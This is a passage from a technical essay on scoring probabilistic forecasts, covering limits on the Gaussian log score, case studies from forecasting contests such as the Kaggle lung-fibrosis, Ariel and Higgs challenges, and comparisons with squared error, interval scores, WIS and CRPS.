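The simplest limit is a minimum σ. Organisers replace any smaller value with the minimum before they calculate the score. Forecasters still can't improve their expected score by misreporting σ. If a forecaster's honest σ is below the minimum, the expected score falls as the scored σ rises above the honest value, so the minimum is the best σ available, and an honest report receives it. The rule is no longer strictly proper, because all values below the minimum score the same, and organisers cannot reward differences in sharpness there. A minimum σ also does little to limit the penalty for extreme results. With a minimum of 0.05, the swapped labels would still lower the score by 32 nats.

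Organisers can also cap the error, so that any miss above, say, 0.30 counts as 0.30. A forecaster whose belief is normally distributed then gains very little by misreporting it. Even if the cap is only two standard deviations of that belief, the σ that maximises the expected score is only 4% below the true one.

Forecasters with lopsided beliefs have more to gain. In the earlier example, a treatment has an 80% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of an effect of 0.50, and the honest report is 0.10 with σ = 0.22.

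| Report | Expected score, no cap | Expected score, errors capped at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, with σ = 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0, with σ = 0.16 | −0.26 | 0.41 |

With the cap, forecasters can expect a better score by predicting the more likely case, because an error of 0.50 is penalized no more than an error of 0.30. A planner would then read a forecast of no effect from someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a large benefit.

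### A floor on each score

A floor on the score directly limits the penalty for a large miss, but it rewards overconfidence. Once a forecast's score reaches the floor, a larger miss doesn't lower it further, while a narrower σ still raises the score of a close prediction.

If an organiser counts every negative score as zero, a forecaster who believes σ is 0.10 on the standardised scale does best by reporting about 0.065, which raises the expected score from 0.97 to 1.04. If the organiser measures the same effects in test points, with 15 points to a standard deviation, the forecaster's σ becomes 1.5 points. Reporting that σ always earns zero, because even a perfect prediction scores below zero before the rule is applied. The forecaster then does best by reporting a σ of about 0.09 points, which is nearly 17 times too narrow.

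A lower floor does less harm, but it still gives forecasters an incentive to understate their uncertainty, and the incentive is strongest for those who are most uncertain. With a floor of −2 on the standardised scale, the best σ to report is about 5% too small for a forecaster whose honest σ is 0.10, and 25% too small for one whose honest σ is 0.50.

### Heavier tails

Another remedy is to replace the normal curve with one whose tails fall more slowly. The Laplace curve has a sharp peak and a penalty that grows in proportion to the miss. The Student t curve looks more like a normal curve, but for very large misses its penalty grows only with the logarithm of the miss. The table gives the scores with each curve scaled to a standard deviation of σ = 1. The t curve has four degrees of freedom, which control how heavy its tails are.

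| Miss, in standard deviations | Normal | Laplace | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −0.35 | −0.63 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.76 | −1.65 |
| 3 | −5.42 | −4.59 | −4.90 |
| 6 | −18.92 | −8.83 | −8.00 |
| 12 | −72.92 | −17.32 | −11.36 |

Each column is still the log score of a density, so a forecaster whose belief has that shape should report it honestly. For other beliefs, the best two numbers change. The expected Laplace score is

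−log(√2 σ) − √2 × (expected absolute miss)/σ,

which is highest when the predicted effect is the median of the belief and σ is √2 times the expected absolute miss. A forecaster with a normal belief should therefore report a σ 13% above the real standard deviation. That hardly matters, since reporting the real one loses less than 0.01 nats. The switch from mean to median matters more. In the 80–20 example the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.10, and assurance calculations and budgets usually start from the mean.

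Organisers could also let forecasters submit a third number for how heavy the tails are. Forecasters who expect occasional large misses could then report that, but the submission form would be more complicated.

### Mixing with a broad baseline

Organisers can instead score a blend of 99% of the forecaster's curve and 1% of a broad baseline, such as the distribution of effects in past trials. The blended density is always at least a hundredth of the baseline's density, so a forecast can score at most 4.6 nats (log 100) below the baseline. If the baseline is a normal curve with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.30, the forecast in the swapped-label trial scores −4.8 instead of −29.9. Blending lowers an accurate forecast's score by only about 0.01 nats.

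Blending works much like a floor, but one that is well below the scores of reasonable forecasts and does not depend on the units, because the baseline's density changes with them too. Honesty is exactly optimal if forecasters accept the 1% as the chance of a gross error and report their belief about an error-free trial. The blend then equals their full belief, just as a forecast of the treatment effect does once an organiser adds the standard error. If forecasters instead widen σ to allow for gross errors, the blend counts those errors twice. For a forecaster with an honest σ of 0.10 and a baseline with the same centre and three times the width, the best σ to report is then about 1% below the honest one. Blending seems the best of these limits for contests with few trials and a real risk of data errors.

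### Kaggle's lung-fibrosis contest

In 2020 the Open Source Imaging Consortium ran a $55,000 contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Entrants predicted how quickly people with pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, would lose lung function. OSIC (2020) counted nearly 40,000 entries. The outcome was forced vital capacity, the volume of air a patient can breathe out, in millilitres. Entrants submitted a prediction and a σ for each measurement, and Wong, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Fibrosis-Net*, give the score as

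score = −√2 Δ/σ′ − log(√2 σ′),

where σ′ is the larger of σ and 70 ml, and Δ is the smaller of the absolute miss and 1,000 ml. It combines three of the remedies above: a Laplace curve, a minimum σ and a capped error. The journal version of *Fibrosis-Net* explains that 70 ml approximates the measurement uncertainty and that the cap prevents excessive penalties.

The best possible score on one measurement is −4.6 and the worst is −24.8. The top three entries averaged −6.8305, −6.8311 and −6.8336. A calibrated Laplace forecast with a constant σ averages −log(√2 σ) − 1, which equals the winning score when σ is about 240 ml. The 70 ml minimum for σ therefore probably affected few of the leading forecasts.

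With a σ of 240 ml, the cap applies to misses larger than 4.2 standard deviations and limits the penalty to 5.9 nats. A measurement recorded wrongly by 2,000 ml would have added a penalty of 11.8 nats without the cap and 34.7 under the Gaussian log score. Even the capped penalty can matter in a close contest, because averaged over 1,000 measurements it comes to 0.006 nats, about twice the gap between first and third place.

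Wong and colleagues' own model scored −6.8188, an improvement of 0.0117 over the winner. They called this improvement significant because it exceeds the gaps between the three winning entries, but those gaps don't measure how much the scores would vary with other patients.

The metric is still in use. *AutoScientists* (2026) includes it in a benchmark for teams of AI agents, with 1,908 predictions for only 18 test patients. *Prognostic Model for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Using Context-Aware Sequential-Parallel Hybrid Transformer* (2025) uses a Laplace score because it resists outliers better than a Gaussian one. It compares its score of −6.51 with the contest winner's −6.83, but gives the formula without the minimum or the cap, so the two scores may not be quite comparable.

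### The Ariel challenge

The European Space Agency plans to launch its Ariel telescope in 2029 to study the atmospheres of about 1,000 planets around other stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks a slightly different share of the light at each wavelength, depending on the gases in its atmosphere. In the NeurIPS 2024 Ariel Data Challenge, entrants received simulated telescope images and predicted this share at 283 wavelengths, with a σ for each. *A public dataset of Ariel simulated observations* (Mugnai, Yip and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and the scoring.

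The organisers used the Gaussian log score with no limit on individual penalties. They added it up over all wavelengths and planets to get a total L, and rescaled that total:

score = (L − L_ref)/(L_ideal − L_ref).

L_ref is the total for a reference forecast that always uses the mean and standard deviation of the training data. L_ideal is the total for perfect predictions with σ = 10 parts per million (ppm), which is more precise than any real analysis could be. The final score runs from 0 to 1.

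This rescaling is harmless if organisers fix both constants in advance. L_ideal is fixed, but L_ref is not quite, because it depends on the test results. In a contest with only one trial, the divisor would be smallest when the result was close to the reference forecast, so forecasters could gain by shifting their reports towards that forecast. With hundreds of planets, any one result barely changes the divisor.

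The harder problem was that the test planets differed from the training planets. Their atmospheres contained other gases, some orbited stars that were not in the training data, and about 35 blocked far more light than any training planet. *NeurIPS2024 Ariel Data Challenge* (Blanchard, Casino and Gierschendorf, 2025) reports scores for seven versions of the team's entry. The cross-validated score comes from training planets the team held back, and the private score from hidden test planets.

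| Version | Mean σ, ppm | Cross-validated score | Private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 235 | 35.2% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 76 | 54.9% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 217 | 36.7% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 76 | 54.9% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 57 | 59.9% | 39.7% |
| 6 | 27 | 55.9% | 45.1% |
| 7 | 37 | 66.4% | 49.9% |

The two versions with the widest forecasts did slightly better on the private planets than in cross-validation. The other five did worse, and version 2 fell by 22 percentage points, to below the team's first attempt. Version 2 also used 158 features of the data instead of 10, which may have made its predictions worse on new planets, so the change in σ may not be the only cause of the drop.

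The cross-validated scores suggest how large the private errors were. If a version's errors match its σ, its average score is log(σ/10 ppm) + ½ nats below the ideal. Assuming that the reference is 5.65 nats per wavelength below the ideal, this formula reproduces the cross-validated scores of the first five versions to within half a percentage point, so their σ probably matched their errors on familiar planets. On the same scale, version 2's private score of 32.7% means that its errors on the hidden planets were nearly twice its stated σ. Widening every σ to match would have recovered about 11 of the 22 points.

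Versions 1 to 5 used a fixed σ. For versions 6 and 7, Blanchard and colleagues trained 50 models on different samples of the data and used the standard deviation of the models' predictions as σ. This measures how much the models disagree but does not capture any error they share, as with the weather model whose five runs differed too little. Version 7 still had the team's best private score, although that score was 16 points lower than in cross-validation. The team calls it the highest score "among all submissions", meaning its own, since it also says it did not rank among the leaders.

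They calculate that version 7 would have reached 80% in cross-validation if every σ had matched the size of the actual miss, which is the best σ in hindsight. With normal errors, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.64 nats below that score on average, or about 11 points on this scale. The realistic target was therefore about 69%, and version 7 had reached 66%. Its uncertainty estimates were close to the best possible on familiar planets, so cross-validation gave little warning of what would happen on new ones.

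The organisers' own neural networks had the same problem. To estimate σ, Mugnai and colleagues ran each network many times with random parts switched off and measured how much the predictions varied. For the better network, the prediction error rose from 86 ppm on familiar planets to 542 ppm on test planets, but σ stayed about the same. Multiplying every test σ by 1.4 raised the score from 0.425 to 0.457. By the rescaling formula, this helps only if the typical error is at least 1.17 times the stated σ. On familiar planets, multiplying σ by 0.7 instead raised the score from 0.502 to 0.519.

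Mugnai and colleagues advise against such corrections because they are specific to one dataset, and a contestant could not have known the factor without seeing the answers. Adding 50 test planets to the training data worked better, halving the error to 271 ppm and raising the score to 0.491. Adding 700 planets reduced the error to 150 ppm but raised the score only to 0.495, because the error bars did not narrow as the predictions improved.

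### Training models on the score

Forecasters can also train a model to maximise the Gaussian log score directly, but the formula creates a trap. At each step, training moves the predicted mean in proportion to

(observed − predicted)/σ².

If the model predicts some cases badly early in training, it can raise the score quickly by increasing their σ. The larger σ then slows the correction of the mean. For the same miss, the gradient on the mean is 25 times weaker at σ = 0.5 than at σ = 0.1. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) warns that a network may use high variance to explain poor means instead of improving them.

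*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) found that training often gets stuck this way, and proposed multiplying each case's loss by σ²ᵝ. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting β = 1 makes the mean learn as it would under squared error. The paper suggests starting with β = 0.5, which makes the push in the example 5 times weaker instead of 25. Another remedy is to have the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of the mean and variance, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a simple test in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), the predicted mean followed a linear trend with the usual outputs but collapsed to a constant with the alternative ones.

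Giving uncertain cases less weight helps when they really are noisy, and *Halo* (2026) presents learned variances as a way to make forecasts more accurate. But noisy cases are hard to distinguish from cases the model hasn't learned yet. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) avoids this problem by training the mean first and estimating the variance afterwards.

Even after the mean is fixed, σ can be too small, because a model's errors on its own training data are usually too small and σ is often fitted to them. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested two modified losses on a problem with normal distributions, including the one above with β = 1. That loss gained about 0.9 nats on new data, less than a tenth of the gap to the paper's own method, which fits σ to errors on data that the mean was not trained on. Both modified losses left the model overconfident. Held-out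 data help only if they resemble the cases being predicted, which the Ariel team's held-out planets did not.

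## Comparison with squared-error and interval-based scores

Many contests use scoring rules other than the Gaussian log score. Some rules measure only how far the prediction was from the result, and others check whether the result fell inside a predicted interval. All these rules favour good forecasts in some sense, but they can rank the same forecasters differently.

### Squared and absolute error

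The squared error is (observed − predicted)², and lower is better. Its expected value is lowest when the prediction is the mean of the forecaster's belief, as in the proof for the log score. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the formula does not include σ and a forecaster can therefore submit any σ without affecting the score.

Absolute error, the distance between prediction and result, is lowest on average when the forecaster predicts the median. The mean and the median are the same for a symmetric belief, but not in the earlier 80–20 example, where the treatment probably does nothing but could have a large effect. Lindgren notes that many applied papers calculate absolute error from the predicted mean, so a worse forecast can score better if its mean is closer to the true median.

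Squaring also gives large errors more weight. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares five predictions of the same curve. One is 0.1 too high everywhere. Another is exactly right except on a fifteenth of the range, where it is off by 2. Their average absolute errors are similar, 0.10 and 0.13, but their average squared errors are 0.01 and 0.27. The prediction with the large local error ranks fourth of the five on squared error, but first under a rule that hardly distinguishes large errors from small ones.

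If the organisers fix one σ for all forecasters and trials, a forecaster's total Gaussian log score is a constant minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², so the log score and squared error rank forecasters identically. If σ varies between trials, the log score divides each squared error by that trial's 2σ², so errors count for more where the stated σ is smaller.

If the organisers set σ at 0.05 for a large trial and 0.15 for a small one, the same squared error counts nine times as much in the large trial.

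| Forecaster | Miss, large trial | Miss, small trial | Sum of squared errors | Log-score penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 1.50 |

B has the lower squared error, but A has the better log score, by 0.53 nats. A's large miss was in the trial where chance alone could easily have produced much of the error.

When forecasters choose σ themselves, the log score also depends on how well they choose it, and the effect can be large. Lindgren fitted models to 20 simulated observations whose spread changed along the range, then tested them on 2,000 new ones. One model let σ vary and another assumed it was constant. Their average squared errors, 6.99 and 7.39, differ by 6%, but the reported Dawid–Sebastiani scores imply a log-score gap of 1.66 nats per observation, or a density ratio of more than five.

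### Removing chance error from squared error

Squared error has one practical advantage for treatment effects, because chance error is easy to remove from it. If the observed effect is unbiased and its chance error is independent of the prediction, then on average

(observed − predicted)² = (treatment effect − predicted)² + (standard error)².

Subtracting the squared standard error from each squared error gives an unbiased estimate of the squared error against the true treatment effect. Absolute error has no equally simple correction.

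Suppose two forecasters have average squared errors of 0.016 and 0.013 over the same trials, and the average squared standard error is 0.010. Before the adjustment, their typical errors look similar, at 0.126 and 0.114. Subtracting the average squared standard error leaves 0.006 and 0.003, so their typical errors against the treatment effect are 0.077 and 0.055, and the first forecaster's is 41% larger.

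The adjustment subtracts the same amount from the score of everyone who forecast the same trials, so it cannot change their ranking. Ferro's correction to the log score can give forecasters a reason to misreport, but this adjustment does not, because they cannot influence the amount subtracted.

The adjusted squared error from one trial is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy. In the reading example, the forecast missed by 0.10, so if the standard error is also 0.10, the adjusted squared error is zero. A zero does not show that the forecast matched the treatment effect, since a miss of 0.05 would have given a negative value. Even over 50 such trials, a forecaster who knew every treatment effect would typically have an average adjusted squared error about 0.002 above or below zero.

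### Contests judged on error

The NeurIPS 2022 causal challenge used data from the online education platform Eedi and asked entrants to predict how much a lesson on one mathematics topic would help pupils with another. *NeurIPS Competition Instructions and Guide* (2022) explains that, for the part based on real results, researchers randomly assigned pupils to a lesson on a related or unrelated topic between two short quizzes. The treatment effect was the difference between the groups in the share of correct answers.

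Entrants submitted one number per experiment, with no σ, and the organisers ranked them by root mean squared error (RMSE). They calculated it as if the experimental estimates were the true effects, so someone who knew every treatment effect would still have had an RMSE roughly equal to the typical standard error. This does not affect the ranking, but the RMSE overstates how far the entrants were from the treatment effects. Another part of the challenge used simulated pupils, for whom the organisers knew the exact effects.

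The 2016 causal inference competition went further than point error. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, describe how entrants estimated treatment effects from simulated studies without random assignment. The organisers ran the automated methods on 7,700 datasets and reported the following separately:

- RMSE and bias
- the coverage and average length of 95% intervals
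- the error in predicting individual people's effects
- computing time

Separate criteria exposed a problem with the intervals of one entry, h2o, that RMSE alone would have hidden. h2o was among the four best original submissions on RMSE and bias, and it was one of only two original submissions whose intervals reached 95% coverage. But those intervals averaged 6.1 standard deviations of the outcome in length, while the median treatment effect was 0.68. Dorie and colleagues call intervals of that kind almost useless.

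Another method, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), had 95% intervals that covered the true effect about 82% of the time. A modified version came close to 95%, with intervals about 50% longer. If the errors were normal, widening the original intervals by 46% would have raised coverage as much, so the modification seems to have worked mainly by widening them. To rank the methods overall, readers had to decide for themselves how much extra length the extra coverage was worth.

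### Why coverage alone is not enough

Coverage is easy to explain and tests σ directly, but a forecaster can achieve perfect coverage without knowing anything about the trials. To get 80% coverage, they can submit an interval from minus a million to a million for four out of five trials, and a zero-width interval at an absurd value for the fifth. Exactly 80% of the results will then fall inside their intervals, although none of the forecasts is useful.

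Honest forecasters can have a milder version of the same problem. Cai, Haugh and Li (2026) warn in *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* that a method for predicting investment losses can have the right coverage on average but cover too few outcomes in extreme markets, where losses may be largest.

Adding average width to the criteria rules out the absurd intervals, but a forecaster can still exploit the criteria. Suppose a forecaster's honest σ is 0.05 for half the trials and 0.25 for the other half. Honest 80% intervals have an average width of 0.38. The forecaster can keep 80% coverage overall and reduce the average width to 0.33 by covering 96% of results in the trials with the smaller σ and only 64% in the rest. This works because the extra coverage adds little width when σ is small, while the reduced coverage saves more width when σ is large. The forecaster then looks calibrated and 14%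 sharper, although none of the intervals has the 80% coverage it claims.

### The interval score

The interval score avoids this by charging each interval for its own miss. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside).

Lower is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside costs ten units of width.

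The factor 2/α makes honest reporting optimal. Raising the upper end u by a tiny amount always increases the width penalty by that amount, but it reduces the penalty for a miss by 2/α times as much whenever the result is above the interval. The increase and the expected reduction balance when the probability of a result above u is α/2, so for an 80% interval the best upper end is the 90th percentile of the forecaster's belief distribution. By the same argument, the best lower end is the 10th percentile.

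In the example with easy and hard trials, the honest intervals have an expected score of 0.53 and the manipulated ones 0.58. The interval score would also have combined two of the 2016 competition's criteria. If BART's errors were normal, intervals with 82% coverage instead of 95% would have scored 29% worse on average than correct ones. h2o's score could not have been better than 6.1, the average length of its intervals.

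The interval score depends on two percentiles, whereas the Gaussian log score depends on the mean and standard deviation. Both rules lead to the same honest report when the forecaster's belief is normal, but to different reports for other beliefs. In the 80–20 example, the 10th and 90th percentiles are −0.12 and 0.50. The normal forecast with those percentiles has a σ of 0.24 and a mean of 0.19, nearly twice the forecaster's actual mean of 0.10.

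When errors have heavy tails, the interval score is better than the log score if planners want correct intervals. In the earlier case where one trial in twenty has much larger errors, the interval score leads the forecaster to report the σ that gives 80% coverage, instead of the wider σ that is best under the log score.

### Several intervals at once

A single interval doesn't describe the rest of the forecast, so epidemic forecasters usually submit several. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the system of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of US deaths and hospital admissions. Each team gave a median and 11 central intervals, with coverage from 10% to 98%.

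The weighted interval score (WIS) combines them. With K intervals and a median m,

WIS = [ ½|observed − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score at level αₖ) ] / (K + ½).

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ, so each unit of distance outside an interval adds the same penalty, whichever interval it is. With no intervals (K = 0), the WIS is the absolute error of the median. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the de facto standard for probabilistic epidemic forecasts.

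Earlier contests on influenza and dengue had divided the possible outcomes into bins and applied the log score to the probability of the correct bin. The Hub used percentiles instead because case and death counts early in the COVID-19 pandemic varied so much between places and weeks that it was hard to choose sensible bins. Percentiles work on any scale, but they do not determine the density at the observed outcome, so organisers cannot calculate a log score without assuming the shape of the distribution.

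The influenza contest had also altered its log score. It replaced any score below −10 with −10, and until the 2018/2019 season it gave credit for probability assigned to bins near the correct one. Bracher and colleagues point out that both changes make the scoring rule improper.

The WIS also splits into the average width of the intervals, a penalty for results below them and a penalty for results above them. At Novartis, where almost every team predicted too large an effect, this would have separated the penalty for the shared overestimate from the penalty for wide intervals.

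### The CRPS

With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast probability of a result at or below x, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ observed)]² dx,

where the indicator 1(x ≥ observed) is one for values of x at or above the result and zero below it. The integral therefore adds up, over every possible threshold, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. An equivalent formula is

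CRPS = E|X − observed| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the result. The second gives back part of that distance, because a forecast with honest uncertainty has to be spread out.

For a normal forecast, the formula becomes

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where z is the standardised error, φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the area under that density to the left of z. The CRPS is strictly proper, and it is in the units of the outcome. When σ shrinks to zero it becomes the absolute error, so a forecaster who gives a single number and one who gives a whole distribution can compete on the same scale.

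### One result under four rules

In the reading programme example, the forecaster predicted 0.30 and the trial reported 0.20. Higher values are better for the log score and worse for the other rules.

| σ | Log score | Squared error | CRPS | 80% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −2.97 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.69 |
| 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.26 |
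| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.64 |

Squared error gives a four-way tie because all four forecasts have the same centre.

σ = 0.08 gets a better (lower) interval score than σ = 0.10 because both 80% intervals contain the result and the one for σ = 0.08 is narrower. It extends 0.1025 on each side of the prediction, just far enough to include the result. With σ = 0.07, the result would have been just outside the interval, and the penalty for missing would have raised the score to 0.28. The score doesn't depend on how close a result inside the interval is to the centre.

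The CRPS ranks the forecasts in the same order as the log score, but the differences are much smaller. The forecast with σ = 0.03 has a CRPS only 38% higher than the best of the four, although its density at the result is a 47th of the best forecast's. Reducing its σ to zero would raise its CRPS only to 0.10, the absolute error, whereas the log score falls without limit as σ shrinks. A forecast with σ of about 0.38 would also have a CRPS of 0.10.

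The σ that scores best in hindsight also differs between the rules. It equals the miss under the log score, 1.2 times the miss under the CRPS and 0.78 times the miss under the 80% interval score. These differences disappear on average if the forecaster's belief is normal, because reporting the σ of that belief then gives the best expected score under each rule.

The rules still differ in how heavily they penalize a wrong σ. The next table shows the average loss when the forecast mean is correct and the errors are normal. The log-score column is in nats, and the other two columns show how much higher the penalty is than for a forecast with the correct σ.

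| Reported σ divided by honest σ | Log score | CRPS | 80% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.90 | 16% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 0.81 | 8% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 16% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 47% | 119% |

The log score penalises halving σ two and a half times as much as doubling it. The CRPS penalises halving σ half as much as doubling it, and the 80% interval score penalises it a little over half as much. An organiser who is mainly worried about overconfidence therefore has a reason to choose the log score.

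This can change which forecaster scores better. In the earlier example of three trials with misses of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01, the forecaster with σ = 0.10 beat the one with σ = 0.03 by 1.70 nats. The 80% interval score gives the same ranking, with totals of 0.77 for σ = 0.10 and 0.85 for σ = 0.03 (lower is better). The CRPS reverses it, with totals of 0.109 and 0.104, because the narrower forecaster's gains on the two close predictions outweigh its loss on the one that missed by more than three standard deviations.

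### Which trials count most

The CRPS, absolute error and interval score are all in the units of the outcome, so they are easier to explain than a log score in nats. A headteacher can readily understand that a forecast was off by about 0.06 standard deviations, or one test point. But organisers cannot sensibly add a CRPS in test points to one in percentage points. Differences in log score do not depend on the units, so organisers can add them across trials with different units.

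Standardising the outcomes solves only part of the problem, because the CRPS and squared error still give the most weight to the trials with the noisiest results. Suppose the correct σ is 0.20 for a small trial and 0.05 for a large one. Doubling σ worsens the expected log score by 0.32 nats in both trials, but it adds 0.018 to the expected CRPS in the small trial and 0.005 in the large one. The CRPS therefore gives four times as much weight to the same relative mistake in the small trial. For squared error, moving the prediction by half a standard deviation adds 16 times as much to the expected score in the small trial as in the large one.

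David Bolin and Jonas Wallin examine this problem in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. The obvious remedy is to divide each score by the score of a reference forecast, but they warn that such ratios are generally improper. They propose the scaled CRPS instead:

scaled CRPS = −E|X − observed| / E|X − X′| − ½ log E|X − X′|.

This score divides the distance from the result by the forecast's own spread, then applies a logarithmic penalty for that spread, similar to the Gaussian log score. Higher is better, and the rule is strictly proper. The four reading forecasts, from narrowest to widest, score −1.26, 0.01, 0.06 and −0.13. Their ranking is the same as under the log score, but the narrowest forecast is 1.3 below the best instead of 3.9.

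Pion and Vazquez (2025) use the scaled CRPS and check coverage separately in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea to rare events such as extreme rainfall.

Organisers sometimes want to give more weight to trials with a large spread. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease cases by county, a rule that ignored scale would treat a 10% error in a small county as equal to a 10% error in a large one, although the second affects far more people. The same argument applies to treatment effects if the spread reflects what is at stake, but not if it is large only because the trial recruited few patients.

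### Large misses

For a normal forecast, the log score's penalty grows with the square of the miss, while the penalty under the CRPS, WIS or interval score grows in proportion to the miss. In the earlier trial, swapped labels put an accurate forecaster far behind a vaguer rival. The table shows how many similar, correctly reported trials the accurate forecaster would need, on average, to catch up.

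| Rule | Accurate forecaster's deficit | Average gain per correct trial | Trials to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 30.1 nats | 1.42 nats | 21 |
| 80% interval score | 2.97 | 0.37 | 8 |
| Squared error | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3 |
| CRPS | 0.25 | 0.10 | 3 |

Squared error recovers quickly because it does not take into account that the accurate forecaster had claimed high precision.

A large miss can also dominate a comparison when both forecasters were badly wrong. In an example by Bolin and Wallin, two models predict two quantities. Both are centred exactly on the first result, but one has a σ of 0.01 and the other 0.1, so the sharper model leads by 2.3 nats. Both miss the second result by more than five standard deviations, but the vaguer model gains 2.4 nats there because its prediction is slightly closer and its σ slightly larger. It therefore scores better overall on both the log score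 and the CRPS, while the scaled CRPS ranks the sharper model higher.

Bracher and colleagues give an example in which the log score and the weighted interval score (WIS) rank two forecasts differently. One forecast of the hospital beds needed has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The number needed turns out to be 190. The first forecast has a slightly better log score (−9.37 versus −9.69) because its wider curve gives 190 a higher probability. The second has a better WIS (87.8 versus 103.9, where lower is better) because more of its probability is near 190.

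The second forecast seems more useful for someone preparing beds. A manager who planned for its 95th percentile would have had 128 beds instead of 118. But there is a stronger case for the log score when judging which model better describes the epidemic, because the result was less likely under the second model. Bracher and colleagues suggest choosing the rule by the consequences of different errors, and say the log score may be more suitable when a single misguided forecast would do serious harm.

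### The Fair Universe Higgs challenge

A physics contest held at NeurIPS in 2024 combined coverage and width in a single score. Entrants wrote programs to analyse simulated particle collisions and estimate the signal strength, which is the number of Higgs boson events divided by the number that the standard theory predicts. The simulations included distortions such as a miscalibrated detector. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results.

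For each simulated experiment, the program returned an interval that should contain the true signal strength 68.27% of the time, which is the probability that a normal variable falls within one standard deviation of its mean. According to FAIR Universe's *Evaluation*, programs that produced an estimate and a σ could submit the estimate plus and minus σ. The same estimate and σ could also have been used to compute a Gaussian log score.

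The organisers instead calculated the average width w and the coverage c over N experiments, and then

score = −ln[ (w + 0.01) × f(c) ].

The function f(c) penalises wrong coverage. Its unit is the chance variation in coverage, σ₆₈ = √(0.6827 × 0.3173/N):

- f(c) = 1 if c is within 2σ₆₈ of 0.6827
- f(c) = 1 + [(0.6827 − 2σ₆₈ − c)/σ₆₈]⁴ if c is lower
- f(c) = 1 + [(c − 0.6827 − 2σ₆₈)/σ₆₈]³ if c is higher

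The score penalises low coverage more steeply because particle physicists consider it worse to understate uncertainty than to overstate it. The free band avoids penalising a well-calibrated program for ordinary chance variation in coverage. *Fair Universe Higgs Challenge Scoring and Examples* (Diefenbacher, 2023) explains that the organisers took the negative logarithm of the original score, w × f(c), because it could become very large and because it was unintuitive for the lowest score to win. It adds that they included a small constant with w because intervals of zero width would otherwise always win, whatever their coverage. With the constant at 0.01 and 1,000 experiments, such intervals score about −10.6.

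The rule is not proper. It pools coverage over all experiments, so a program can gain by covering too much where the signal is easy to measure and too little where it is hard, as in the example with easy and hard trials. The free band also rewards slightly narrow intervals. With 1,000 experiments, the band starts at 65.3% coverage, and a program with normal errors and exactly that coverage would have intervals 6% narrower than correctly calibrated ones, without any penalty.

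On the public leaderboard, which used 1,000 experiments per entry, the top three teams scored 0.878, 0.823 and 0.179. The organisers then ran all the programs on the same 100,000 new experiments. The scores fell to −0.582, −0.576 and −2.16, and the first two teams swapped places. A bootstrap analysis, which repeatedly resamples the results to measure how much the scores vary, could not reliably separate the top two teams, so they shared first place and received $2,000 each.

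The formula may explain the fall. If the organisers calculated σ₆₈ from all 100,000 experiments, the penalty-free band shrank from about 2.9 percentage points on either side to 0.3. A coverage error of half a point would then have been enough to lower the leading team's score from 0.878 to −0.582 with no change in width. The same error would not have lowered the score on the public leaderboard. Scores from the two stages are therefore not comparable, even for the same program.

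A program that ignored the collision data could have scored well above third place in the final stage and only 0.11 below the winners. The true signal strength was always between 0.1 and 3. Suppose the program reported that whole range in a random 68.27% of experiments and a zero-width interval in the rest. Its coverage would be correct, its average width would be 1.98, and its score would be about −0.69. On the public leaderboard, it would have finished far behind the winners and the third-place entry.

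Benato and colleagues report a much milder trick, in which entrants cut off every interval at 3 because they knew the contest used no higher value. Physicists could not do that with a real measurement. Unlike the mixture of huge and empty intervals, though, the cutoff relied on correct information about the test, and a proper score would have rewarded it too.

The average interval score would have removed these incentives without changing the format. For a 68.27% interval, it adds a penalty of 6.3 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. It would not have forced exact coverage, but the organisers could have published the coverage alongside the score.

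### Choosing a rule

Squared error is enough if planners need only a predicted effect, and subtracting the squared standard error makes the size of the errors easier to interpret. Absolute error is less sensitive to outliers, but it rewards predicting the median, which can leave out most of the value of a small chance of a large benefit.

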